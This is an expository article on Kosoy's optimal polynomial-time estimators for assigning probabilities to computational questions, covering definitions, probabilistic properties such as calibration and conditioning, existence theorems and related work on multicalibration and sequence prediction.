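# Kosoy's optimal predictor schemes: probabilities for computational questions under limited resources

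## Uncertainty about computations and the definition of an optimal estimator

An optimal polynomial-time estimator is an efficient algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical questions it has no time to solve, and does so about as accurately as any efficient algorithm could. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea in forum posts in 2015 and 2016, mostly under the name "optimal predictor scheme", and then in a long paper. The idea belongs to the study of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement whose truth follows from what a reasoner already knows, but which the reasoner has not computed or proved. In the standard example, someone understands every line of a program's source code but does not know what the program will print.

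### A bet on a licence plate

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) introduces the problem with a bet. Two friends are out walking when a car passes with the plate number 7614829. The first friend says the number is composite and offers the second odds of 10 to 1 against its being prime. The first friend is not good at mental arithmetic and is plainly guessing.

The other friend cannot test a seven-digit number for primality in her head either, but she can estimate the chance that it is prime. By the prime number theorem, roughly one number in ln N is prime near N, and 1/ln(7614829) is about 0.063. The number is odd, which doubles the chance, and it is not a multiple of 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4. Her estimate is therefore about 24%. At 10 to 1 the bet is worth taking whenever the chance of a prime exceeds one in eleven, so she takes it. She loses,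 because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

Taking the bet was still reasonable, but neither of the usual accounts of probability can explain why. A frequentist has no frequency to observe, since this number either is prime or isn't. A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of confidence, but classical Bayesian theory recognises only missing information as a source of uncertainty. The bettor had all the information, because the number's seven digits determine whether it is prime, and lacked only the time to work it out. The theory therefore allows only the probabilities 0 and 1, and the correct one here is 0.

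With more time, she would have raised her estimate with each further prime that failed to divide the number. By the same rule of thumb, it would be a little above 60% after she had tried every prime up to 269. The next prime, 271, divides the number, so her estimate would then drop to zero. "The probability that 7614829 is prime" therefore has no definite value until we specify how much computation the reasoner may do.

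The bet conveys the intuition but is not an instance of Kosoy's theory, as she concedes in a footnote. Her theory equates "efficient" with polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Primality testing is efficient in this sense, since Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a deterministic polynomial-time test in 2002 that rests on no unproved assumptions (PrimePages, *Finding primes & proving primality*). A polynomial-time estimator can therefore work out the answer and has no need for interesting probabilities. The example needs a tighter limit. Kosoy suggests NC, the class of problems that a parallel computer with a reasonable number of processors can solve extremely fast, but she doesn't develop that variant.

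### Why a family of questions

Most earlier work on logical uncertainty, from the logician Haim Gaifman onwards, tried to give a probability to every sentence of some formal language. Kosoy doubts that every sentence has a meaningful probability, and compares three sentences.

A direct test can settle a bet on "7614829 is prime", and anyone can work out beforehand how long the test will take. "There are no odd perfect numbers" is harder to bet on. (A perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does.) If an odd one exists, finding it could take any amount of time, and if none exists, no search can confirm that. A proof might settle the bet, but only between people who are completely certain that the axioms behind it are consistent, and nobody can say in advance whether a proof exists or how long it would take to find. The third sentence is the continuum hypothesis,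 which is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. No direct check can confirm or refute it, and the standard axioms of set theory don't settle it either, so it is hard to see how anyone could win a bet on it.

This is a good reason to care about when bets pay out. Taken alone, it is a weaker reason to give up on sentences, since one could consider only sentences of the first kind. The theory doesn't enforce that restriction either. It accepts any bounded function as the source of true answers, and Kosoy's 2015 post *Optimal predictor schemes* proposes applying it to the set of true sentences of a formal logic.

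A more compelling reason seems to be that accuracy on a single question is trivial. For any yes-or-no question, either the program that prints 1 or the program that prints 0 answers correctly and immediately. Even if nobody knows which one is correct, the best efficient algorithm for that question is perfect, so the mathematics doesn't represent the uncertainty. This argument no longer applies when one algorithm has to answer an unending series of questions.

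An optimal estimator gives probabilities to a whole family of questions at once, as MIRI's December 2016 announcement, *New paper*, stresses. The family comes with a probability distribution, which determines how often each question turns up. A mathematical statement therefore has no single probability in this theory, because the right estimate depends on how the question was chosen. For example, the probability that 7614829 is prime is about 24% if it is a random seven-digit number with no factor of 2, 3 or 5, but 50% if a puzzle-setter chose it by tossing a coin between a large prime and a product of two large primes.

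### From conditional expectation to limited computation

The definition builds on a simple model that does not involve computation. Let X be a finite set of questions, D a probability distribution on X, and f(x) the true answer to question x. Someone draws x from D and reveals only a partial description, m(x). The sensible estimate of f(x) is the conditional expectation, which is the average of f, weighted by D, over the questions that share that description.

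One can also define the same function without conditional expectations, by minimizing error. A function Q on X is "efficient" if it depends on x only through m(x), and its error is E[(Q − f)²], the average squared difference from the truth. The conditional expectation has the smallest error of all efficient functions. If Q gives the estimate c to every question with a given description, its mean squared error on those questions is the variance of f among them plus the squared distance between c and the average of f. The choice of c doesn't affect the variance, and the second term is zero exactly when c equals the average.

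For the plates, m(x) could record whether a seven-digit number is divisible by 2, by 3 and by 5. The best estimate of the probability that the number is prime is then 0 if it has such a divisor and about 24% otherwise, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.049. Declaring every number composite is right more than 93% of the time but has a higher mean squared error, 0.065.

Forecasters know this measure as the Brier score, and lower is better. It is a *proper* score, meaning that it rewards honesty: a forecaster who believes an event has probability p gets the best expected score by reporting p. It also works when answers are arbitrary real numbers, in which case the best report is the expected value. (Kosoy calls it the only score with this last property. That is too strong, since a whole class of losses known as Bregman divergences shares it, but squared error is much the easiest to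 work with.)

Kosoy keeps the score but changes what "efficient" means, limiting the computation an estimator can do rather than the information it receives.

Each question is a binary string, or "word". A word ensemble is a family of distributions over words, with one distribution D^K for each value of K. K consists of one or more whole numbers, called size parameters, and larger values typically mean longer and harder questions. A distributional estimation problem consists of a word ensemble and a bounded function f that gives the true answers. When f takes only the values 0 and 1, the questions are yes-or-no and the estimates serve as probabilities.

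An efficient algorithm takes K and a question x, runs in time polynomial in K, and may use random coin tosses. It may also receive an advice string, which is extra information that depends on K but not on x. All questions of the same size come with the same advice, so the string cannot simply contain the answer to the question at hand, but it can contain anything that helps with questions of that size in general. The advice need not be computable. MIRI compares an algorithm with advice to a program with infinitely long source code. Kosoy prefers to think of it as an algorithm that answers quickly after a slow precomputation, though she limits this interpretation to computable advice. An algorithm that uses no advice is called uniform, because one ordinary program handles questions of every size.

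A theorist using the framework chooses a limit on the length of the advice (none, a constant number of bits, logarithmic in K, or polynomial in K) and a similar limit on the number of coins the algorithm may toss. Raising these limits can make optimality easier to achieve by admitting more candidate estimators, but it can also make it harder by admitting more competing estimators that the optimal one has to match.

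### The definition

Fix a distributional estimation problem (D, f), limits on advice and coin tosses, and a set F of error functions that count as asymptotically small. An efficient algorithm P with bounded outputs is an **optimal estimator** for (D, f) when, for every efficient algorithm Q, there is a function ε in F such that for all K

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(K).

The averages run over questions x from D^K and over the algorithms' coin tosses. This means that no efficient rival has a Brier score lower than the estimator's by more than a vanishing amount. The function ε may differ between rivals, but a single ε is enough for all rivals built from finitely many programs under common resource limits. A closely related definition, the orthogonality condition, requires instead that no efficient test correlate with the estimator's errors.

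The definition includes ε because, without it, only a perfect solution could qualify. For any particular K, some rival program contains a table of answers to the questions of that size. The table is finite, so it adds only a constant to the program's length and running time, and the rival's score at K can be as close to zero as one likes. If the definition required the lowest possible score, P would have to match such a rival at every K. A vanishing error term removes this problem, because any single rival can store only finitely many answers, so its advantage from the table vanishes as K grows.

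But this also means that the definition puts no constraint on any finite set of questions. One could replace an optimal estimator's output on every seven-digit number with nonsense and it would remain optimal. The definition therefore doesn't support the 22% in the licence-plate story, even if one tightens the resource limit as Kosoy suggests. She defines a standard for long-run performance, so someone deciding whether to accept this bet today has to hope that a good method for large numbers is also good for small ones.

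The set F is called a fall space, and it can be any set of bounded, non-negative functions of K that satisfies three conditions. The sum of two functions in F is in F. Any function smaller than a member of F is also in F. And F contains at least one function of the form 2^(−h(K)), where h is a polynomial, so that exponentially small errors, such as those from rounding, can be ignored. The strictest common choice is the set of negligible functions, which fall faster than 1/k^d for every power d. A more lenient one contains everything below a constant multiple of 1/(k + 1). The choice matters because a problem may have an optimal estimator for a lenient fall space but not for a strict one.

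Complexity theorists already used the term "heuristic algorithm" for an algorithm that gives definite answers and has a negligible chance of being wrong on a random question. Having one is equivalent to having an estimator with a negligible Brier score. Kosoy asks for less, because an optimal estimator's score can stay at 0.05 or 0.2 for ever, provided no efficient estimator does noticeably better. Every problem with a heuristic algorithm also has an optimal estimator. The converse is false if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) exist, because they can be used to construct yes-or-no questions on which the constant estimate ½, with a Brier score of ¼, is already optimal.

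An optimal estimator may output numbers below 0 or above 1, though clipping them to that range keeps it optimal. More seriously, it may assign a probability of exactly 1 to something false. Squared error gives such a mistake a fixed penalty, so if the mistake is rare enough, its contribution to the average error is within what ε allows. A logarithmic score, which gives false certainty an infinite penalty, might help, but Kosoy notes that it has its own difficulties and doesn't pursue it.

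### From predictors to estimators

The terminology changed several times, and the older posts are confusing without a guide. Kosoy's first version, the "optimal predictor", appeared in an early draft, *A complexity theoretic approach to logical uncertainty (Draft)*. Its efficient algorithms were families of Boolean circuits of polynomial size, and its error term had to be negligible. At a workshop on logical uncertainty in May 2015, Kosoy and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI looked for ways to extend these predictors from single statements to statements built with "and" and "not". A reader of the draft asked whether any non-trivial problem had an optimal predictor, and wanted an example like the digits of π. The examples from one-way functions in the later paper partly answer this question, but they depend on an assumption that most cryptographers make.

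*Quasi-optimal predictors* weakened the requirement on the error term and gave a problem that has a quasi-optimal predictor but no optimal one. The most important change came in *Optimal predictor schemes*, where Kosoy added a second size parameter for the computing resources available to the predictor. The first parameter sets how large the questions are and the second sets how long the predictor may work on them, much as the bettor's estimate depended on both the plate and how many primes she had time to try. With this addition and a lenient enough "error space" (later called a fall space), Kosoy proved that every distributional decision problem has an optimal scheme.

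By March 2016, Kosoy considered schemes so much more important than their predecessors that she gave them the shorter name "optimal predictor". The original object became a "flat optimal predictor", so "optimal predictor" means different things in posts from before and after that month. The post that announced the change already used algorithms that toss coins and take short advice strings, instead of circuits, and covered questions whose answers can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Later in 2016, the paper introduced the name "optimal polynomial-time estimator", which Kosoy shortens to "optimal estimator". She revised the paper with Alexander Appel in 2019.

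## How optimal estimates behave like probabilities

Kosoy defends treating optimal estimates as probabilities by checking whether they follow the ordinary rules of probability, since minimizing average squared error doesn't by itself make a number a probability. Things rated 70% likely should be true about 70% of the time, the estimates for exclusive alternatives should add up, and independent chances should multiply. Most of the rules hold approximately, though several need extra assumptions.

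### A hidden bit

The simplest example comes from cryptography. If g is a one-way function and s is a random string of k bits, an efficient algorithm that receives g(s) has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Even so, g(s) may reveal part of s. A *hard-core predicate* is a yes-or-no property of s that is quick to compute from s, but that an efficient algorithm given only g(s) cannot guess with probability noticeably above ½.

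A theorem of Goldreich and Levin gives such a property for any one-way function. A second random string r of k bits is published alongside g(s), and the hidden bit is the parity of the bits of s at the positions where r has a 1. If s is 1011 and r is 0110, the relevant bits of s are the second and third, which are 0 and 1, so the hidden bit is 1.

Kosoy turns this into an estimation problem. The question is the pair (g(s), r), and the true answer is the hidden bit. She assumes g is one-to-one, so g(s) determines s and each question has exactly one right answer, which a reasoner with unlimited time could find. For a reasoner with polynomial time and no advice, the constant estimate ½ is optimal, with a Brier score of ¼.

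To see why, suppose that some efficient estimator Q, with outputs between 0 and 1, had a score of ¼ − δ. We could turn Q into a guesser by tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability Q and guessing whatever it shows. The chance of a wrong guess is the average distance between Q and the hidden bit. That is at most the square root of the average squared distance, √(¼ − δ), which is at most ½ − δ. For example, a score of 0.24 would give a guesser that is right at least 51% of the time. If δ were more than negligible, the guesser would contradict the definition of a hard-core predicate.

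So the right estimate is ½ even though the answer isn't random. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe the same ambiguity in machine learning. A large squared error may mean that the outcomes are random, or that they are deterministic but too complex for the models under consideration, and the error alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The orthogonality condition

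For the general rules, Kosoy relies on a condition that is easier to calculate with than optimality. An efficient estimator P with bounded outputs meets the **orthogonality condition** when, for every efficient test S with bounded outputs, there is a function ε in the fall space such that for all K

|E[(P(x) − f(x)) · S(x, P(x))]| ≤ ε(K).

This condition can be read as a game in which an adversary sees the question and the estimate, then places a bet S, positive if she thinks the estimate is too high and negative if she thinks it is too low. She wins (P − f)·S. The condition is that no efficient adversary can make an average profit or loss that stays noticeably away from zero. Showing her the estimate matters only when P tosses coins, since otherwise she could run P herself. In the hidden-bit example, P is always ½, so the condition is that no efficient test correlates with the bit.

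The name comes from geometry, where the line from a point to the nearest point of a plane meets the plane at a right angle. If we think of the efficient estimators as the plane and the true answers as a point outside it, the best estimator's error should be at right angles to everything an efficient algorithm can compute.

An optimal estimator meets the condition because a winning adversary would show how to improve it. Let S lie between −1 and 1, and write c for her average profit, E[(P − f)S]. The rival P − tS shifts each estimate a little in the direction she recommends, and its Brier score is

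E[(P − tS − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2tc + t²E[S²].

Since P is optimal, this score is lower than P's by at most ε, so 2tc ≤ t² + ε. Setting t = √ε gives c ≤ √ε, and setting t = −√ε gives c ≥ −√ε. The rival needs a suitable t for each K, so the theorem requires advice, but a string of logarithmic length is always enough.

No better proof could remove the square root. If an unbiased estimator meets the orthogonality condition, raising all its outputs by 0.01 increases its Brier score by only about 0.0001, but the constant bet S = 1 then earns 0.01.

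The converse needs neither advice nor a square root. For any efficient rival Q,

E[(P − f)²] = E[(Q − f)²] − E[(P − Q)²] + 2E[(P − f)(P − Q)].

An adversary who is given P's estimate can compute P − Q by running Q and subtracting its result, so if P meets the orthogonality condition, the last term is asymptotically small. The middle term only lowers P's score, so P is optimal. The orthogonality condition is therefore slightly stronger than optimality.

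### Multicalibration in machine learning

Machine learning has a closely related condition, multicalibration, which comes from research on fairness. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, define several versions of it together. In the version closest to Kosoy's, called swap multicalibration, a predictor p must satisfy

E[c(p(x), x) · (y − p(x))] ≤ ε,

where y is the observed outcome. The inequality must hold for every test c that, at each fixed value of the prediction, belongs to some chosen class C. Ordinary multicalibration allows only tests that multiply a function of the prediction by a member of C. If the tests ignore the prediction altogether, the condition becomes the weaker one of multiaccuracy, and if C contains only constants, it becomes plain calibration.

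This is the orthogonality condition with C in place of all efficient algorithms, except that the error has the opposite sign. But a machine-learning researcher picks C and a tolerance ε and has to learn p from samples of one unknown distribution, while Kosoy allows every polynomial-time test and requires only that the error become small as K grows. She cites none of the multicalibration literature, and the resemblance alone is not evidence that either influenced the other.

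The choice of benchmark class matters because a predictor can do at least as well as every member of the class and still be badly biased. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) construct an example in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*. Let x be a string of several random bits and y their parity, and let each benchmark function read a single bit. One bit carries no information about the parity, so the constant prediction ½ is at least as good as any of them. Raising the prediction to 1 whenever the parity is 1 improves the predictor, but its average prediction is then ¾, while only half the answers are 1.

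An estimator that is optimal among all efficient algorithms cannot be biased like this, because correcting the bias would produce another efficient algorithm with a lower error. In the example, subtracting ¼ from every prediction would cut the Brier score from ⅛ to 1/16, but the corrected predictor is not one of the single-bit functions.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the statements she rates about 75% likely, about 75% are true. For an optimal estimator, take a band of estimates from a to b, and let α be the share of questions whose estimates fall inside it. Kosoy proves that the average true answer to those questions lies between

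a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α)

for some ε in the fall space. Suppose the estimates in the band are too high by δ on average. A rival that copies P elsewhere and subtracts δ inside the band lowers the Brier score by αδ². Since P is optimal, αδ² is at most ε, so δ is at most √(ε/α). The rival needs enough advice to specify δ accurately. Polynomial advice is sufficient for any fall space, and logarithmic advice for some.

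If ε is 0.0001 and a quarter of all estimates lie between 0.7 and 0.8, the error is at most 0.02, so between 68% and 82% of those statements are true. If only 1% of estimates lie in that band, the error can reach 0.1 and the range widens to 60–90%. The bound is useless once α, the fraction of estimates in the band, is as small as ε. It is still better than √ε/α, the bound we get from the orthogonality condition when we derive that condition from optimality. The weaker bound is 0.04 when a quarter of estimates lie in the band and already 1 when 1% do.

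The same formula, applied to the band that contains only 1, limits how often an estimator can be wrong when it outputs 1. If ε is 0.0001, an estimator that outputs 1 on a quarter of the questions can be wrong on at most 2% of that quarter. If it outputs 1 on only 1% of the questions, it can be wrong on up to 10% of those.

Calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecaster is good. Gopalan and Hu point out that a forecaster who always announces the overall average is perfectly calibrated, and that a medical predictor can be calibrated for patients in general but not for those with a particular history. An optimal estimator does better on both counts. It has to use whatever an efficient algorithm could use to lower the Brier score, so it can't just announce the average when a better efficient forecaster exists. Kosoy's theorem also applies to any group of questions that an efficient algorithm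 can pick out, with α as the group's share.

But the guarantee doesn't hold for a group of just one question. If all k-bit strings are equally likely, a single string has a share of 2^(−k), and the bound doesn't constrain its estimate unless ε is even smaller. An estimate of 0.7 for one statement therefore gets its meaning from the groups the statement belongs to, and the truth of that statement alone can't confirm or refute it.

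### Sums and conditions

Linearity is the easiest rule to prove. If P₁ and P₂ meet the orthogonality condition for f₁ and f₂ on the same word ensemble, then for any rational numbers t₁ and t₂, the estimator t₁P₁ + t₂P₂ meets it for t₁f₁ + t₂f₂. The combined error is the same combination of the separate errors, so if no efficient test correlates with either, none correlates with the combination. An estimator known only to be optimal also meets the condition, but with the error bound weakened to its square root. For two properties that never occur together, the estimates add, and if P is a good estimate for a property, 1 − P is a good estimate for its negation. The 2015 post *Optimal predictor schemes* already listed additivity and several of the other rules for yes-or-no questions, and the later paper extends them to expected values.

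Conditional probability can reasonably be defined in two ways. Suppose we want the chance that a number's smallest prime factor ends in 7, given that the number has exactly two prime factors. We could restrict the distribution to numbers with exactly two prime factors and look for an optimal estimator there, which can assume that the condition holds. Or we could keep the full distribution, estimate the chance that a number has both properties, and divide by the estimated chance that it has exactly two prime factors.

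Classical probability defines conditional probability as a ratio. Here the restricted estimator has its own definition, so its agreement with the ratio needs a proof, which Kosoy gives in both directions. If the numerator and denominator meet the orthogonality condition, so does their quotient on the restricted distribution. Conversely, multiplying a restricted estimator by an estimate of the condition's probability gives a good estimator for the event and the condition together.

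The multiplication is easy to check. Let A be 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, let P_A be the estimator for A, and let R be the restricted estimator for f. Then

P_A·R − A·f = (P_A − A)·R + A·(R − f).

Because R is efficient, an adversary betting against P_A could use it in her test, so the first term averages out. The second term is zero where the condition fails, and where the condition holds, it averages out because of R's own orthogonality.

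Both theorems require the condition to have a positive probability q at every K, and the allowed error on the restricted distribution is 1/q times larger. If the condition holds 1% of the time, an error of 0.0001 becomes 0.01. The quotient also needs clipping to a fixed range because the estimated denominator can be zero or close to it.

### Products

The rule that probabilities of independent events multiply is harder to carry over. Once we fix a question x, the answers f₁(x) and f₂(x) are fixed too, so any useful notion of independence has to refer to computation. Informally, f₁ is independent of f₂ if learning f₂(x) doesn't help an efficient algorithm estimate f₁(x). Kosoy doesn't formalize this in general, but she proves the product rule for some situations where this kind of independence plausibly holds.

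The most natural one has two questions, x₁ and x₂, drawn separately. Suppose P₁ and P₂ meet the orthogonality condition for their own problems. Suppose also that one efficient sampler can generate questions like x₁, and another can generate questions like x₂ together with estimates of their answers that are unbiased on average. Then P₁(x₁)·P₂(x₂) meets the condition for the product of the true answers. A problem with the second kind of sampler is called samplable. Kosoy compares it to an exam whose examiner knows the answers despite having no more computing power than the candidates.

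To see why the theorem needs the samplers, split the error:

P₁P₂ − f₁f₂ = P₁(P₂ − f₂) + (P₁ − f₁)f₂.

The first term causes no problem, because P₁ is efficient and can be part of a test against P₂. The second contains f₂, which may be too hard for any efficient test to compute. The sampler lets an adversary betting against P₁ generate an x₂ together with an estimate of its answer, so the adversary doesn't have to compute the answer to a given x₂.

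Hidden bits satisfy this requirement, since whoever picks s and r can compute the hidden bit before publishing the question. For two separately generated questions, the estimate that both hidden bits are 1 is therefore ½ × ½ = ¼. Some such assumption is necessary, because the estimates that a single hidden bit is 1 and that it is 0 are also ½ each, but the correct estimate that it is both is 0.

A more general version covers two properties of the same question, where the first depends only on one part of the question. Given that part, an efficient sampler must be able to fill in the rest at random and estimate the second property without bias on average. The sampler may use random advice. For separately drawn questions of polynomial length, polynomial advice makes this requirement almost automatic, because the advice can contain a sample question and its answer, but with little or no advice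 the requirement is a substantial restriction.

### Uniqueness and the choice of distribution

Kosoy shows that two equally good estimators mostly agree. If they didn't, it would be odd to speak of *the* probability of an answer. Suppose P and Q both meet the orthogonality condition for the same problem under the same resource limits, and nearly all questions have polynomial length. An adversary can use P − Q to bet against either estimator, so E[(P − f)(P − Q)] and E[(Q − f)(P − Q)] are both asymptotically small. Subtracting the second from the first gives E[(P − Q)²], which must therefore be small as well.

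This is also an average, so if the mean squared difference is 0.0001, the two estimators may still differ by 0.1 or more on up to 1% of the questions. The theorem doesn't limit their disagreement on questions that the distribution never produces, although a stronger result covers some estimates made under false conditions.

The optimal estimate depends on the distribution from which the question was drawn, so one might object that it describes the person asking as much as the mathematics. Kosoy partly answers this objection. Suppose an efficient algorithm assigns each question a bounded, non-negative weight, and we redraw the questions in proportion to their weights. Given enough advice, an estimator that was optimal for the old distribution remains optimal for the new one without adjustment, but the allowed error is divided by the average weight. For instance, keeping only 1% of the questions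 multiplies the allowed error by 100.

Her proof again constructs a competing estimator. If Q did noticeably better than P under the new weights, then for some threshold, an estimator that used Q on questions with weights above the threshold and P on the rest would beat P on the old distribution, contradicting P's optimality there. So someone with an optimal estimator for all k-bit numbers can keep using it when only numbers ending in 7 turn up.

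The weights must be efficiently computable from the question alone, which rules out some easy ways of changing the distribution. Someone generating hidden-bit questions knows each answer in advance, and can discard most of the questions whose answer is 0 so that 90% of the remaining answers are 1. No efficient algorithm could reproduce that selection from g(s) and r. On the new distribution, the constant estimate 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, while ½ still scores 0.25 and is no longer optimal.

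## When optimal estimators exist and when they do not

Proving that a particular estimator is optimal requires proving that no efficient algorithm does better, and complexity theorists can rarely do that without assuming something like the existence of one-way functions. Kosoy has two existence theorems that avoid this difficulty. In each, the estimator runs the best program available to it, so the proof doesn't have to establish how good that program is.

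### An estimator for every problem

Suppose that the parameter J sets the size of the questions and k sets how long the estimator may run on them. Kosoy proves that every distributional estimation problem then has an optimal estimator, provided that algorithms may use advice of logarithmic length. The estimator's advice string for each J and k is the program with the lowest Brier score on questions of size J among all programs at most about log k bits long, when each runs for k steps. The estimator runs this program on the question and reports the result.

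This estimator is at least as good as any short program that finishes within k steps. But an efficient competing program may take k² steps, or k³ + J⁵, because "efficient" means only that the running time is polynomial in J and k. The estimator can match such a program only at some larger value of k, where that program is one of the candidates. So the proof has to show that the estimator's score at k is seldom much worse than its score at k², or at any other polynomial in J and k.

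The hard part is to find a definition of small error that makes this true for every problem. In the fall space Kosoy uses, an error function ε counts as small if there are a constant M and a polynomial p such that, for every J,

Σ ε(J, k)/(k log k) ≤ M log log p(J),

where the sum runs over all k from 2 upwards and logarithms are to base 2. An error of 1/log(k + 2) is small in this sense. A constant error is not, because the sum of 1/(k log k) grows without limit, and even 1/log log(k + 2) falls too slowly.

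To see why the theorem holds with this definition, consider k = 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the last. If answers lie between 0 and 1, the estimator's score is at most 1 at the first of these values and never drops below 0, so all the improvements from squaring k add up to at most 1. Squaring k can therefore improve the score by 0.1 or more at ten of these values at most. (The score need not fall steadily, but after a large enough polynomial increase in k it is no higher than before, which is enough for the proof.)

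The weights 1/(k log k) extend the argument to all values of k. Squaring k adds exactly 1 to log log k, and the weights between k and k² add up to about 0.48 for any large k, so the weights are spread evenly on a log log scale. A general polynomial increase takes k to at most about k^(log q(J)) for some polynomial q, which adds log log q(J) on that scale. Plotted against log log k, the score is a falling curve, and the area between it and a copy shifted sideways is at most the shift times the curve's height. The total error is therefore at most a constant times log log q(J), as the definition requires. *Optimal predictor schemes* already used this property of log log in the first version of the theorem, which was about circuits.

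### What the theorem costs

The advice may be impossible to compute. The theorem applies to the question of which programs halt as well as to factoring, and for questions like halting it proves that a best short program exists for each J and k without giving a way to find it.

The theorem also guarantees nothing at any particular k. An error function could equal 1 at k = J³ for every J and still count as small, because a single value of k adds at most ½ to the sum. When a reader of *Optimal predictor schemes* asked how fast computing time must grow with question size for the error to vanish, Kosoy replied that no rate of growth is enough, and that one has to average over computing times on the log log scale. Even the average may shrink very slowly. If M = 1 and p(J) = J, then for questions of size 1,000 the definition guarantees an average error below 0.1 only once the average includes values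 of k with more than 10²⁰ binary digits.

A third drawback is that the definition treats some problems as certain even when solving them could take an impractical number of steps. An algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time if it takes at most 2^((log J)^m) steps for some fixed m, which allows about 10³⁰ steps for m = 2 and J = 1,000. If such an algorithm solves a problem, an estimator could be completely wrong until k reaches that number of steps and correct afterwards. Its errors would add only about 0.48 × m log log J to the sum, which the definition allows. Kosoy therefore describes such problems as cases of "complete certainty".

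The estimates also change as k grows. Since k has no upper limit while J stays fixed, brute force eventually answers any computable question. An estimator that outputs ½ at every k for the hidden bits of the previous section is therefore not optimal in this setting. An optimal one has to switch to the actual bit once k is large enough for brute force to find it.

### Searching for the best program

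Kosoy's second theorem replaces the advice with a search, but it applies only to samplable problems, where an efficient algorithm can generate questions together with estimates of their answers. For instance, someone can multiply two large random primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in 7. They already know the answer, but a person who sees only the product may have to factor it to find out.

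When answers lie between 0 and 1, the estimator works as follows:

1. Let l be log(k + 2), rounded down.
2. Use the sampler to generate 2l² questions with estimated answers.
3. Run every program of at most l bits on all of these questions, stopping each run after k steps.
4. Select the program with the smallest average squared difference from the sampler's answers.
5. Run that program on the new question for k steps and report its output.

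For k = 2²⁰, this means 800 sample questions, about 2.1 million programs and up to 1.8 × 10¹⁵ program steps. At a billion steps per second, a computer would need about three weeks. The time is still polynomial in k, because there are only about 2k programs of at most log k bits. This is the advantage of logarithmic advice over the circuits of the first version, which amount to advice of polynomial length and would take exponential time to search exhaustively.

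The sampler's answers may be noisy as long as they are right on average. For a program's estimate p, the sampler's answer t and the true answer f, the average of (p − t)² equals the average of (p − f)² plus the average of (t − f)². The second term is the same for every program, so the noise doesn't change how the programs rank by average error.

If the sampler uses no advice, the estimator uses none either, but it is still optimal even when compared with estimators that use logarithmic advice. Such an estimator's program and advice string together form one short program, which the search will try when k is large enough.

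Kosoy compares the method to two older ideas, agnostic learning and Levin's universal search. In agnostic learning, a learner looks for the best hypothesis in a class without assuming that the class contains a correct one. In Kosoy's method, the class consists of short programs. Levin's universal search also runs all programs, but it looks for solutions that are easy to check, such as the factors of a number. An estimate of 0.3 can't be checked that way, so Kosoy's estimator tests programs on sample questions.

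The guarantee is very weak at realistic sizes. Even with a perfect sampler, the proof shows only that the selected program's expected score is within slightly more than 2/√l of the best program's. At k = 2²⁰, l is 20 and that margin is about 0.45. Always answering ½ gives a score of at most ¼, so the bound is useless here. Reducing the margin to 0.02 requires l = 10,000, so k must be 2^10000. More samples would tighten the bound, but a 20-bit program still can't express much.

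### Predicting sequences

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence by averaging over all the programs that could have produced the bits so far, giving shorter programs more weight. No algorithm can compute it exactly. In a forum post, Kosoy applied her search to a version with limited time. The sampler runs a random program for a limited number of steps, presents the first bits of its output as the question, and uses the next bit to produce the answer. That bit is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the probability that a 1 comes next, so the search yields an optimal estimator without advice. Kosoy also expected this estimator to be optimal for sequences from any one random process that computes each bit in at most quasi-polynomial time, but she had not worked out a proof.

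In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2025), Hirahara and Nanashima prove two comparable results. The first gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in t and predicts the output of any unknown random program with running time t. For most positions in a long enough sequence, its probabilities for the next symbol are close to the true ones. The theorem assumes that an efficient algorithm can approximate *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time.

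That assumption holds if NP problems are easy on average, but fails if one-way functions exist. One-way functions can be used to stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. An algorithm that approximated time-bounded complexity could distinguish them, because the stretched string has a short, fast program and a typical random string does not. So this theorem and the hidden-bit example can't both apply.

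The second result holds without unproved assumptions and is closer to Kosoy's. Hirahara and Nanashima construct polynomial-time predictors that succeed on any family of random bit sequences on which some efficient predictor succeeds. A predictor succeeds if, for any fixed ε, its probabilities are within ε of the true ones at all but a fraction ε of positions. If no efficient algorithm can achieve this, the theorem gives no guarantee, whereas an optimal estimator still has to match the best efficient Brier score. But their theorem covers each family of sequences separately, while Kosoy proved optimality only on average over a mixture of random programs. Hirahara and Nanashima leave open whether agnostic learning, the kind of guarantee Kosoy's search gives, can be reduced to predicting sequences.

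### Problems with no uniform optimal estimator

When MIRI announced the paper, uniform optimal estimators were known to exist only "in some very special cases". Better proofs could add to these cases but could not cover every problem, because some problems have no uniform optimal estimator.

No uniform estimator is optimal for a problem in which all questions of size J have the same answer, which is 1 if the J-th computer program eventually halts and 0 if it runs for ever. One bit of advice for each J would be enough to answer every question perfectly. A uniform estimator doesn't have that bit, but to be optimal it would have to do as well as a rival that does. This follows from comparing a uniform estimator P with two uniform rivals, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. If P is optimal, its score exceeds the first rival's by at most some small ε₀ and the second's by at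 most some small ε₁. At every J, one of these rivals is perfect, so P's score is at most ε₀ + ε₁. P would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

The same reasoning works for any constant number of advice bits, since there are only finitely many possible advice strings and each defines a competing uniform estimator. It also rules out uniform optimal estimators for many problems that are merely slow to solve. With the summation fall space, P is accurate only for most values of k, so Kosoy draws k at random from a quasi-polynomial range, using the weights from the sum, and rounds P's estimate to 0 or 1. The result is correct with probability at least ⅔. A problem of this form therefore has no uniform optimal estimator if no randomized algorithm can solve it that reliably in quasi-polynomial time.

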